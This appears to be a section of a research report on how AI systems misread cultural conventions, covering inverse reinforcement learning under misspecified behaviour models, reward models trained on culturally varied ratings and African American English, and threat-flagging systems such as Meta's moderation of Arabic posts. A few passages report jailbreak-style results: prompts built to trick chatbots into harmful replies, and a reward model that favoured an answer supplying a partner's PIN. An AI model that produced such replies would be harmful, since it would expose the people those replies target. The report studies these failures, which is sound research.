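*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) examines which errors in the behaviour model still let a system infer a good enough reward function, given unlimited data. A reward function counts as good enough if it has the same best policies as the true one. For a system that assumes Boltzmann rationality, the paper proves that this is guaranteed if and only if the person's best action in every situation is also their most likely one, provided that they take every action at least occasionally. A person who makes the best choice 60% of the time and picks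 at random otherwise doesn't fit the Boltzmann formula, but the system would still find the best policies.

Ritual refusal passes this test if the designer knows the host will ask again, because refusing the first offer is then both the guest's best action and her most likely one. It fails if the designer thinks the host won't ask again, because the best action for a guest who wants tea would then be to accept, which she does only 5% of the time.

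The designer is therefore wrong about what follows from an action, which engineers call the dynamics. Skalse and Abate show that the standard behaviour models offer no guarantee when the assumed dynamics are wrong. The same is true of the discount rate, which sets how much less people value later rewards. If a system overestimates how much people dislike waiting, it may infer that a guest who puts off her tea until the third offer hardly wants it.

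A wrong value for the rationality parameter β does no harm when it only rescales the inferred reward. A system that assumes perfect optimality lacks this protection and tolerates no errors.

In 2023, Skalse and Abate classified reward functions only as equivalent or not, and supposed that slightly wrong dynamics would still give roughly the right answer. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the functions rank all policies identically. However, they prove that even an arbitrarily small error in the dynamics or the discount rate rules out any guarantee of a distance below 0.5, at which the two reward functions are almost unrelated.

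This seems to conflict with the result of Hong and colleagues, who also derived a limit for people with wrong beliefs about the dynamics. But that limit applies only when log-concavity holds and a single reward function fits the data best, and it is extremely loose. With the values from their grid world (five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount rate of 0.98), it allows a KL divergence of up to 75,000 times the error in the dynamics. Their experimental results are much more reassuring than this limit. Skalse and Abate describe the worst case over all possible reward functions, and acknowledge that ruling some out in advance might remove the problem.

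Skalse and Abate also prove that a behaviour model is safe against small errors only if very different wishes always produce clearly different behaviour. No continuous model, including Boltzmann rationality, has this property. For example, suppose one guest likes tea very slightly and another dislikes it very slightly. If β = 1 and accepting and refusing differ in value by 0.01 units for each guest, the first accepts 50.2% of the time and the second 49.8%, so opposite wishes produce nearly identical behaviour.

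This example alone shouldn't worry a designer much, since a nearly indifferent guest loses little if the robot misjudges what she wants. Skalse and Abate's measure still rates the mistake as large because it doesn't account for how strong a preference is. Under ritual refusal, however, guests who badly want tea also behave almost like guests who don't, and those who want it lose more when the robot misjudges them.

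### When it is better to ignore the behaviour

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with systematic biases, such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They used simulations because nobody knows a real person's reward function for certain, which makes it hard to tell whether a system has inferred it correctly. They scored each system by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, so lower scores are better.

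When the system wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, its inferences were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In one case, a person on a grid headed for a small reward nearby because they didn't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. The system inferred that they valued the small reward nearly as much as the large one.

The tea example gives the same result. Suppose half of all guests want tea and the robot sees each guest's response to one offer. If the robot keeps its prior, its average log loss is 0.693. Updating with the true figures lowers the loss only to 0.690, because a first refusal is such weak evidence, while updating with the literal model raises it to 1.17. A designer who knew nothing about local manners would do better to have the robot disregard first refusals than take them literally.

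*Human irrationality* also reports that, in many simulations, a system that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness helped. The designer who set the refusal rates at 92% and 95% would likewise score about 0.690 after one offer, almost as well as with the true figures. The small errors in those rates matter only when the system adds up hundreds of responses, but then they can be dangerous.

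Biased behaviour can reveal more about a person's wishes than perfectly rational behaviour, if the system models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences, drivers who planned seven steps ahead all behaved much the same, so the system learned almost nothing about their preferences. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead sometimes went off the road to overtake, depending on how much they cared about speed, so their behaviour gave the system about half of the information it needed to identify their preferences.

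A convention of refusing at first makes a first refusal nearly useless as evidence of what someone wants, but it also makes the response to a third offer worth watching.

None of these experiments varied culture. Every demonstrator in *Human irrationality* was simulated. Hong and colleagues pooled their ten players into a single policy, and in their acknowledgements they thank members of their own laboratory and institute at Berkeley for the demonstrations. A designer can learn from these experiments how certain kinds of error behave, but not how large the errors are when a model built in one community interprets people from another.

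### What newer theory adds

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* measures how sensitive a person's behaviour is to each part of their reward function. The system needs fewer demonstrations to learn the parts that affect behaviour more. If a part has no effect on behaviour in a given setting, no number of demonstrations there will be enough to learn it. The proposed method therefore chooses settings where behaviour reveals more about the reward function, and in experiments it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

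The third offer of tea is such a setting. When a guest wants tea, her response to the third offer shifts the log-odds by about 1.15 on average, some 70 times as much as her response to a first offer. The robot would learn as much from about three visits that reached a third offer as from 180 visits with only one offer. But the designer can't know this without already having the right figures for each stage of the exchange.

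*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) calls inference from behaviour alone highly brittle. Like the false-belief method of Reddy and colleagues, it relies on tasks where the reward is already known, which can take a lot of data. Suppose guests who want tea refuse 95% of first offers. A designer would need about 800 first offers to guests known to want tea to estimate that rate to within 1.5 percentage points, which is half the difference between their refusal rate and that of guests who don't want tea.

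Using Boltzmann's formula can itself cause errors. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) shows that it is the only consistent choice if three conditions suit the task: people have coherent preferences between gambles, they choose better options more often, and the odds between any two options don't depend on what else is available. The last condition fails when some options are near-duplicates. If a language has three polite phrases for refusing tea and one for accepting it, and a guest values all four equally, the formula predicts that she will refuse 75% of the time. With only one phrase for refusing, it would predict 50%. A system could mistake this effect of vocabulary for a difference in preference. Economists have models that group similar options together, but the paper notes that their use in training chatbots on human preferences is still largely unexplored.

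A guest may also still be learning the local customs. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* compares two assumptions about such people. If we assume only that their choices come to do as well, on average, as the best fixed choice, a system can work out which choice is best for them, but no method is guaranteed to find how much better it is. If we assume that they settle into Boltzmann-rational behaviour, the system can also recover the relative values by counting how often they make each choice. These relative values are only as reliable as that stronger assumption.

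Sometimes the system has to act while several goals are still possible. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose listing every reward function that fits the evidence and choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss. Suppose that leaving a guest without tea she wants is a loss of 4, and pouring tea she doesn't want is a loss of 1. After a ritual refusal, both goals are still possible, so the robot should pour, because it then risks a loss of 1 rather than 4. If even the best action risked too large a loss, Lazzati and Metelli would have the designer collect more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee.

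This protects the guest only if her true goal is on the list. A designer who treats a refusal as proof that she doesn't want tea has already removed that goal.

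## Learning from ratings given by people of different cultures

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. A rating is also behaviour that a system has to interpret. Someone who gives an answer four stars out of five may be delighted with it or politely disappointed.

### Turning choices into a reward model

Developers usually fit a reward model to many thousands of choices between two answers to the same prompt. The model gives each answer a score, *r*, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the scores of two answers into a predicted choice:

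$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β set to 1, so a rater should pick A 73% of the time if A scores one point more than B. The training program then applies a penalty, the log loss, which is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. The program adjusts the model slightly to reduce the total penalty and repeats this over the whole dataset. Finally, developers train the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

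According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), many of the datasets that developers use for this purpose assume the Bradley–Terry formula, which has no term for the rater. If 80% of the ratings favour A over B, the best fit gives A a score 1.39 higher than B. The fitted scores are the same whether everyone somewhat prefers A and picks it 80% of the time, or 80% of raters always pick A and 20% always pick B. This is because the formula assumes that all raters behave the same way and treats the minority's choices as random error.

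### The same opinion, a different score

Some developers ask for scores instead of choices, which introduces another problem. Suppose that two groups of raters agree that answer A is good, B is mediocre and C is bad. One group criticises freely and the other is reluctant to. On a five-point scale, they give these invented scores:

| Answer | Blunt group | Polite group |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 4 | 5 |
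| B | 2 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 3 |

If both groups rate every answer, the averages put the answers in the right order. But if only the blunt group rates B and only the polite group rates C, then C gets 3 and B gets 2, although everyone prefers B. This could easily happen when each group rates answers in its own language.

When ratings are averaged, groups that use more of the scale have more influence. For example, two groups of equal size might feel equally strongly but prefer different answers. If one group rates the two answers 5 and 1 and the other rates them 3 and 4, the averages are 4 and 2.5, so the answer preferred by the group that uses extreme scores ranks higher.

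Rating habits differ between cultures, though the differences can be modest. In *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales*, Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995) gave high school students 57 questions with seven-point scales. Japanese students chose the midpoint 17 times on average, Taiwanese students 15, Canadians about 13 and Americans about 12. The Americans chose the ends of the scale 15 times on average, and the other groups about 13.

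To see whether these habits distorted comparisons between countries, Chen, Lee and Stevenson merged the scale's seven points into three. The number of questions on which Japanese and American students differed significantly fell only from 47 to 46. It fell from 27 to 16 for Canadians and Americans, whose real differences were smaller. Rating habits may therefore matter more in ratings of chatbot answers than in many surveys, because two answers from the same chatbot are often close in quality.

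A more recent reanalysis also found that rating habits can matter when the effect being studied is small. An earlier study of 45 countries had reported that love was most intense at a middling level of economic development. Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024), in *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*, adjusted for the preference for extreme scores among people in some countries. The curve relating love to development became about half as strong and could no longer be distinguished from a flat line, although the data don't rule out a weak curve.

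*Culture is Everywhere* (2025) warns that such habits enter the feedback used to train language models. Some probably come from manners. *Clusters of cultures* cites a finding that people in Spain, Italy and Greece tend to agree with survey statements, regardless of content, more than people in Germany, France and England do. *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities* notes that many researchers attribute this tendency among American ethnic minorities partly to the value these groups place on politeness.

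Translating a rating scale can also change how strong its words are. *Rating versus ranking* (Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues, 2009) cites an experiment that measured how strong people find such words. "Good" and "very good" scored 74 and 87 in English, but their Japanese equivalents scored 91 and 101. So a Japanese rater who picks the word for "good" may be expressing more enthusiasm than an American who picks "very good".

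A designer could rescale each group's scores to have the same average and spread. Harzing and colleagues caution that this may also remove real differences, since a group's high average could come from agreeableness or from liking the answers.

A neutral standard for checking a group's scores is also hard to find. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) studied people from several ethnic groups who had scored the harmfulness of AI-generated images from 0 to 4. Experts had labelled the same images safe or unsafe under fixed guidelines. East Asian and Latino raters distinguished unsafe images from safe ones about as well as other groups did, but their higher scores were the least reliable sign that experts would call an image unsafe. As East Asian raters' scores rose from 1 to 3, the images were not consistently more likely to be ones the experts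 had labelled unsafe.

When Mishra and colleagues used the other raters' judgement as the standard instead of the experts' labels, Black raters matched it least well. The same raters can therefore look careful or careless depending on whose opinion counts as correct. Mishra and colleagues recommend examining the images behind such differences and warn against using their measures to exclude groups.

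### What comparisons leave in place

Asking people to choose between answers solves much of this problem. The blunt and polite groups both prefer A to B and B to C, so their choices are identical. Harzing and colleagues tested a related method by having business students rank solutions to short management problems. Grouping countries by these rankings matched established cultural regions more closely than grouping them by the students' ratings of what they wanted from a job. The advantage may come partly from the questions, because the students ranked and rated different things.

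Groups still differ in how consistently they choose. If one group picks A over B 90% of the time and another does 60% of the time, the best-fitting differences in score are 2.20 and 0.41. The reward model treats this gap as a difference in how much better A is. But the second group may be less consistent because it is working in a foreign language, which Harzing and colleagues suggest could make answers more random.

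Rating habits also return if developers ask raters how much better the chosen answer is. And a rater may pick the answer that seems respectable instead of the one they would want to receive. *Individual and culture level components of survey response styles* found that changing the response format altered people's habits but did not eliminate them.

### Judging a text by the wrong conventions

Even an accurately recorded choice can mislead if the rater misunderstands the text. Suppose an Iranian user asks a chatbot to answer a dinner invitation. One draft politely refuses at first, as the Iranian etiquette of taarof requires, and the other accepts at once. A rater in Ohio might pick the second because it seems clearer and friendlier. The system has correctly learned which draft the rater prefers, but the rater has misjudged how the host will take that draft.

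Hiring local raters should reduce such mistakes, but local raters don't all apply the same standard. For *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), native Arabic speakers scored chatbot responses from 1 to 5 for cultural appropriateness. Each of the 50 most disputed responses received both a 1 and a 5. In almost all of these cases, raters at both extremes gave coherent reasons but used different criteria. The 50 responses were chosen for being disputed, so we can't infer from them how common such splits are.

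*CARE* (2025) reports high agreement among native Chinese, Arabic and Japanese speakers who judged answers about their own cultures. Its raters were international students and Japanese workers who had lived abroad, and this shared experience could have made them more alike than people at home.

Researchers have also begun to test reward models on culturally specific answers. The benchmark in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) covers ten cultures and four areas: common knowledge, values, safety and language. A reward model passes an item by scoring the preferred answer above several rejected ones. This works for facts about a holiday, but on questions of manners, a model could fail for giving the highest score to an answer that some local people prefer and others reject.

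### How reward models score African American English

The most detailed evidence concerns African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) point out that listeners who don't speak it often perceive it as offensive, which has already affected hate-speech labels. They took 1,843 prompts with paired answers, mostly in standard American English, and used fixed rules to rewrite them in African American English, assuming that people would still prefer the same answers.

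All 17 reward models in the study picked the preferred answer less often after the rewriting. The average drop was 4 percentage points, the largest was 7, and 12 of the drops were statistically significant. Given the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model correctly favoured the answer that refused to help. When the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it favoured an answer that supplied a PIN.

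It is less clear whether reward models penalise the dialect itself. All 17 gave the rewritten answers lower scores than the originals. But when Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no significant difference. These texts were mostly social media posts without prompts, so they differ from what reward models usually score. The lower scores for the rewritten answers may partly reflect stilted writing, since student speakers of the dialect rated the naturalness of texts produced by one of the two sets of rules at only about 3 out of 5.

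In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) tested ten reward models by writing each question in both standard English and African American English while keeping the correct answer the same. Eight models gave significantly different scores for the two dialects. On average, scores were higher for standard English on algorithm problems and for African American English on logic and planning problems. All of these effects were small.

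The two studies support the claim that reward models judge African American English less accurately. They give weaker support to the claim that the models always penalise it. Unfamiliar spelling could explain some of the lost accuracy, but probably not all of it. When Yang tested chatbots on reasoning problems, rewriting the problems in the dialect reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, while translating them or adding random typing errors reduced it by at most 1.2.

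All 17 models in the earlier study also favored standard English answers to messages in African American English. This may be what many users want, even though it looks like bias. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot that used it less trustworthy than one that used standard English. A developer who made the chatbot match every user's dialect could therefore misread those users in a new way.

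### What a reward model learns from people who disagree

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. A rater's culture is usually hidden context, because developers pool everyone's choices anonymously.

We might expect pooling to produce an average of what people want. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it produces something else. With unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another answer. For *n* answers, we can write it as

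$$\text{Borda}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

Suppose that raters compare three replies to someone who is grieving. One is secular, one is religious and one balances the two. From best to worst, 60% of raters order them secular, balanced, religious, and the other 40% order them balanced, religious, secular.

| Reply | Against secular | Against balanced | Against religious | Borda count |
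|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Secular | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Balanced | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Religious | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks the balanced reply first, even though 60% of raters prefer the secular one to both alternatives. The Bradley–Terry formula, fitted to these numbers, predicts that raters will pick the balanced reply over the secular one 58% of the time, but they actually do so 40% of the time. If the developers had never shown anyone the religious reply, the model would have ranked the secular one first, so what it learns about two replies can depend on a third.

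A balanced reply may be a good compromise, but the Borda count can also harm a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students about college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay for college. If the information is worth 10 units to the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 unit to everyone else, including it benefits users by 1.2 units on average. But replies that include it lose 80% of the comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

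Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always work out from comparisons alone, however many there are, how much an answer benefits raters on average, because a choice doesn't reveal how much the rater cares. Pooling everyone's ratings does little harm when raters vary around the average in the same way for every answer. Cultural differences probably don't meet this condition, since they affect some answers, such as religious or indirect ones, far more than others.

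A reward model can at least signal that something is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. In one version of the method, differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in predicted scores when the data covered only helpfulness, and 77% when they covered only harmlessness. When the data covered both, the figure fell to 53%.

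When they scored each answer by the bottom of its range, prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful replies succeeded with 13% of the pairs tested, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. If a designer used the same caution with cultural differences, the chatbot would avoid anything that one community values and another dislikes, and everyone might get bland answers.

### Recording who the raters are

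The method detects disagreement but doesn't explain it. Suppose 30% of raters reject the draft that politely refuses the dinner invitation. They may understand the custom and find it tiresome, or they may think the writer really doesn't want to go. The reward model receives the same 70–30 split in both cases. If the raters want different things, the developers must decide whose wishes should count, or give different users different answers. If the raters have misunderstood the draft, their votes are poor evidence about whether it would serve the user.

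To tell these cases apart, developers need to know who chose what, and preferably why. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links each rating to the rater's pseudonymous profile, and its 1,500 English-speaking raters come from many countries. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports which countries its raters live in. For example, 12.9% of the raters for its multilingual part live in China, and 19.9% of the raters for its coding part live in India.

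The largest dataset of this kind, Community Alignment, comes from Meta. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected it in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and compare it with earlier datasets:

| | Anthropic's dataset | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
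| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons per rater (median) | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The last row matters most for separating different wishes from misreadings. With one rater per prompt, no two people judge the same answers, so we can't tell whether raters disagree or just saw different material. Raters in Community Alignment also explained 44% of their choices in their own words.

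Better records don't help if the answers raters choose from are too similar. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in the same five countries to choose among answers selected to reflect different values. Preferences varied widely within every country, so nationality alone would be a poor guide to what a rater wants. Yet 21 language models answering in English nearly always favoured secular values and self-expression, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four independent answers, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time.

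A religious rater who sees four secular replies to a bereavement has to pick one, and the reward model then treats that choice as a preference for secular comfort. Freedman and colleagues studied the same mistake in robots that were wrong about which options a person had. Zhang and colleagues found a simple remedy in asking one model for four answers "that represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%. In training experiments, models became much better at learning each of the values tested. A language model made the choices in those experiments, so they show that training can pick up such preferences when the answers differ enough, but not how well it captures those of real people.

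Developers could also check for misunderstandings by showing raters the two replies to the dinner invitation, recording their choices, then explaining what an Iranian host would understand by each reply and asking again. Raters who switch probably misunderstood the replies at first. Those who still choose the direct acceptance are more likely to be expressing an actual preference. However, some raters may switch, or refuse to, out of politeness towards whoever is asking.

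## Judging systems that flag threats

A chatbot that misreads a polite refusal writes a poor reply, but the same kind of mistake by a system that flags threats may lead to someone losing an account or facing arrest.

Threats are rare, so even a good detector mostly flags harmless people. Suppose a million people include 100 who pose a real threat, and a system detects 90% of them. If its false alarm rate is 1%, it flags 90 real threats and about 10,000 harmless people, so only 0.9% of its flags are right. At a false alarm rate of 3%, it flags about 30,000 harmless people, and 0.3% of its flags are right. For half of the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one harmless person in 11,000.

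One misread custom can raise a group's false alarm rate from 1% to about 3%. If 2% of the group's harmless members use a phrase that the system always treats as a threat, and the system wrongly flags 1% of the rest for unrelated reasons, the group's false alarm rate is 2.98%. The table shows the results if this group makes up a tenth of the population and is exactly as dangerous as everyone else.

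| | Everyone else | Group with the misread custom |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Real threats | 90 | 10 |
| Threats detected | 81 | 9 |
| False alarms | about 9,000 | about 3,000 |
| False alarms left after human review | about 900 | about 1,500 |

The group receives a quarter of the false alarms, and anyone comparing flags per head would think it three times as dangerous as it is. If reviewers don't know the custom either, and so clear only 50% of the false alarms about this group but 90% of those about other people, the group's share of the remaining false alarms rises to more than 60% (last row).

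Repeated screening makes this worse, just as repeated visits made the tea robot more confident in its mistake. Suppose the system treats each flag as independent evidence and assumes a false alarm rate of 1%. If a harmless person uses the phrase every day, the system's estimate of the probability that they are a threat rises from 0.01% to 0.9% on the first day, 45% on the second and 99% on the third.

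### Four causes of a false alarm

A high false alarm rate for one community doesn't establish that a system has misread its conventions. Four different faults can produce the same number:

| Cause | What goes wrong | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Failed recognition | The system gets the words, sound or face wrong | Supply a correct transcript or translation and see whether the alarm stops |
| Prejudiced labels | The people who labelled the training examples judged some groups more harshly for the same act | Show labellers the same act with a different actor |
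| Scarce data | The system has seen too few examples from the group | Add examples and see whether accuracy improves |
| Misread convention | The system recognises the act but assumes the wrong purpose | Ask people who share the convention what the act was for |

This report is concerned only with failures caused by a misread convention. Such a misreading explains why Trobrianders and Spaniards picked different faces as the one about to attack, since both groups could see the photographs clearly. The causes can also combine. Labellers who don't know a custom will produce bad labels even if they aren't prejudiced, and a system trained on those labels will repeat their misreading.

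### A greeting and a cough

In October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself on Facebook with the Arabic for "good morning". Israeli police arrested him because an automatic translation had mistranslated the greeting as "hurt them", as Magid (2017) reported in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post*. Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* quotes a report in the newspaper Haaretz that no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. The police soon released him.

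This was a failure to recognise words. Arabic speakers told Haaretz that Facebook's transliteration was not a real word but could look like the verb "to hurt", according to Gizmodo Australia. With a correct translation, the officers would have read an ordinary greeting, which they could have understood without knowing Palestinian customs.

In the photograph, the man was standing next to a bulldozer. The Forward's *Palestinian Arrested After Facebook Translates ‘Good Morning’ As ‘Attack Them’* reports that this especially worried the police because Palestinians had used bulldozers in attacks. A construction worker has an obvious innocent reason to pose with one, so the officers' expectations seem to have made the bad translation more believable. Facebook admitted the translation error, but there seems to be no public follow-up showing whether officers now check translations before they act.

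Audio detectors in schools make the cruder mistake of flagging harmless sounds as aggression. In 2019 the news organisation ProPublica tested software meant to detect aggression in voices, made by the Dutch company Sound Intelligence and run on microphones sold by Louroe Electronics in California. Hundreds of schools, hospitals, banks, shops and prisons used the detector, more than 100 of them in the United States. A copy of the story in the AI Incident Database describes a student with a chest cold whose coughing produced the message "StressedVoice detected". The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, lists other sounds that set it off, including slamming lockers, laughter and cheering.

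ProPublica found that the software tended to equate aggression with rough, strained and fairly high-pitched sounds. FlowingData's *Aggression detectors* (2019) explains that the software ignores words altogether. It flagged a clip of the comedian Gilbert Gottfried asking whether it was hot.

Schools can make the detector less sensitive, but ProPublica's *Methodology* points out that this doesn't change which kinds of sound it associates with aggression. The change only raises the confidence and the length of sound needed to trigger the alarm, so the detector may also miss more real incidents.

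A stricter threshold wouldn't make such a detector fair to a community whose members usually talk more loudly, either. Suppose harmless people's scores follow a bell curve in each of two groups, and the threshold produces false alarm rates of 1% in the quieter group and 3% in the louder one. If the school raises the threshold until the quieter group's rate falls to 0.1%, the louder group's rate falls to about 0.4%. Both groups have far fewer false alarms, but harmless people in the louder group are now about four times as likely to be flagged as those in the quieter group, instead of three times.

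The ACLU argues that such detectors are unreliable partly because people in different cultures express emotion differently. That is plausible, but ProPublica's test didn't compare cultures. The software failed to recognize the coughing as coughing. The cheering comes closer to a misread intention, because the software detected real excitement and classed it as aggression, but anyone at the school could have told the difference. The test still seems to be the main public evidence about the product, which may have changed since.

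### Angry faces and offensive tweets

Some of the best-known evidence of racial bias comes from programs that read emotions from faces. Rhue's 2018 paper *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* compared the scores that two commercial programs, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, gave to photographs of professional basketball players. On average, Face++ rated Black players twice as angry as White players, and Microsoft's program rated them three times as contemptuous, according to The Conversation's *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*.

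To check whether the Black players had smiled less, Rhue compared players with similar smiles and still found a difference. With Face++, the difference persisted however broadly the players smiled. With Microsoft's program, it appeared when expressions were ambiguous and disappeared as the smiles widened.

Microsoft's pattern is what we would expect from a system with a hostile prior, because a prior matters most when the evidence is weak. Face++ detected the smiles and still scored Black players as angrier, so it didn't simply miss them. Prejudiced labels or training data with too few Black faces could explain both results, but Rhue could only observe the programs' output. A misread convention is the least likely explanation, because the players were in the same American league, the comparison held their smiles constant, and nothing suggests that Black players follow a different custom when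 they smile in photographs.

Later researchers have questioned how far the result extends. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025), published seven years after Rhue's study, notes that Rhue used a small set of photographs and only two racial categories. It also reports that no earlier fairness audit of computer vision had compared performance across more than two observed races.

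*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that in several widely used datasets, tweets with features of African American English were more likely to be labelled toxic. Models trained on these datasets labelled such tweets offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of labelled tweets.

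A higher rate of flags doesn't necessarily mean a higher rate of false alarms, since the tweets themselves might differ. But Sap and colleagues trace the problem to annotators who were insensitive to dialect, and propose telling annotators which dialect a tweet is in.

That remedy could also help distinguish prejudice from ignorance. For example, an annotator might mark a word as offensive when friends use it affectionately in African American English. If the annotator changes the label after learning the dialect, they had probably misread a convention. If they keep it, they may dislike the speakers, or may think the word is offensive whoever uses it. Some annotators might also change their labels just to avoid looking racist. Misreading across cultures is therefore probably part of this case, but it is unclear how large a part. The labels also concern offensive tweets, which are not necessarily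 threats.

Most of the evidence since the 2019 classifiers comes from reward models instead. Those tested in 2025 and 2026 were also less accurate on African American English than on standard English, though they didn't always give it lower scores.

### Arabic and Hebrew posts in 2021

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses classifiers and human reviewers to remove threats and praise of terrorism. During the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021, many Palestinians complained that it was removing harmless posts. Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility) to investigate, and BSR published its findings in September 2022.

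They concluded that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content per user. Meta's systems also detected possible violations at a much higher rate in Arabic, partly because Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Without a Hebrew classifier, Meta missed more Hebrew posts that broke its rules. Some of the inequality therefore came from having a classifier for only one of the two languages, regardless of how accurately it classified posts.

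These figures aren't false alarm rates, because calculating those would require the number of harmless posts in each language. BSR had no data on how often posts in either language really broke the rules. It found no sign that Meta had intended to favour either side, but it did find that Meta's policies and practices had unintentionally biased effects.

All four causes of false alarms may have contributed. An employee of a Meta contractor copied terms from an American sanctions list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, and added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. Users searching for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest in Islam, could no longer find posts under that hashtag. This was a failure of recognition, because the mosque and the brigade share a name.

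BSR also thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic. That dialect is less common, so there may have been too little training data. The classifiers also learned from the decisions of human reviewers, who may not have known the dialect or its customs, so the training data probably included their mistakes. BSR's evidence doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

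Some removals involved no misreading. Hamas governed Gaza and was on Meta's list of dangerous organisations. Meta's rules made no exception for posts praising Hamas's work in government, so a reviewer who understood such a post perfectly would still have removed it.

Each wrong removal could also bring a "strike" against the user, which made their posts harder to find and stayed in place unless they appealed. A person whose ordinary way of speaking triggered the system could therefore accumulate strikes and look like a habitual offender.

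Meta (2025) reports that it has fully implemented 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations and will take no further action on four. Since November 2024, a new system has detected the dialect of Arabic posts and sent them to the reviewers most likely to understand it. This addresses both the scarcity of expertise and the misreading of customs. Meta says it expects fewer errors as a result, but gives no figures. One of the abandoned recommendations was to tell users more precisely how a post broke the rules. Meta says it already does so in the vast majority of cases. Where it doesn't, users will find it hard to point out that the reviewer misunderstood an expression.

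### A title for the dead

"Shaheed" is the clearest large-scale case of a misread convention. People often translate this Arabic word as "martyr", but speakers of Arabic and many other languages also use it for someone who dies in an accident, in a war or as the victim of an attack. Meta treated the word as praise whenever it referred to someone on the company's list of dangerous people, and removed the post. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions and advises it on policy, wrote in *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* (2024) that the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on Meta's platforms.

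Under its rule on the title "shaheed", Meta would remove a resident's complaint about potholes if the road was named after a listed person and its name included the title. It would also remove a post by a human rights campaigner who used the title while condemning a state for executing someone without trial. Meta normally allows people to report on, discuss or condemn those on its list, but it didn't apply these exceptions to "shaheed".

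The error was in the assumed link between the word and the speaker's purpose. The system recognised the word correctly, and Arabic examples of it were plentiful. The error didn't require prejudiced labels either, because a fair reviewer who followed the rule would have removed the same posts. If Meta trained a classifier on those reviewers' decisions, the classifier could match its labels almost perfectly and still misjudge what people meant.

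An invented example shows how little the word "shaheed" can reveal about a post's intent. Suppose that 20% of posts naming a dead militant are meant as praise. Suppose also that the word appears in 90% of those posts and in 70% of the others, because people customarily use it to refer to the dead. Seeing the word raises the probability of praise from 20% to only 24%. Now suppose that a picture of a weapon appears in 40% of the posts that praise the militant and 5% of the others, whether or not they use the word. A post with both the word and a weapon has a 72% chance of being praise.

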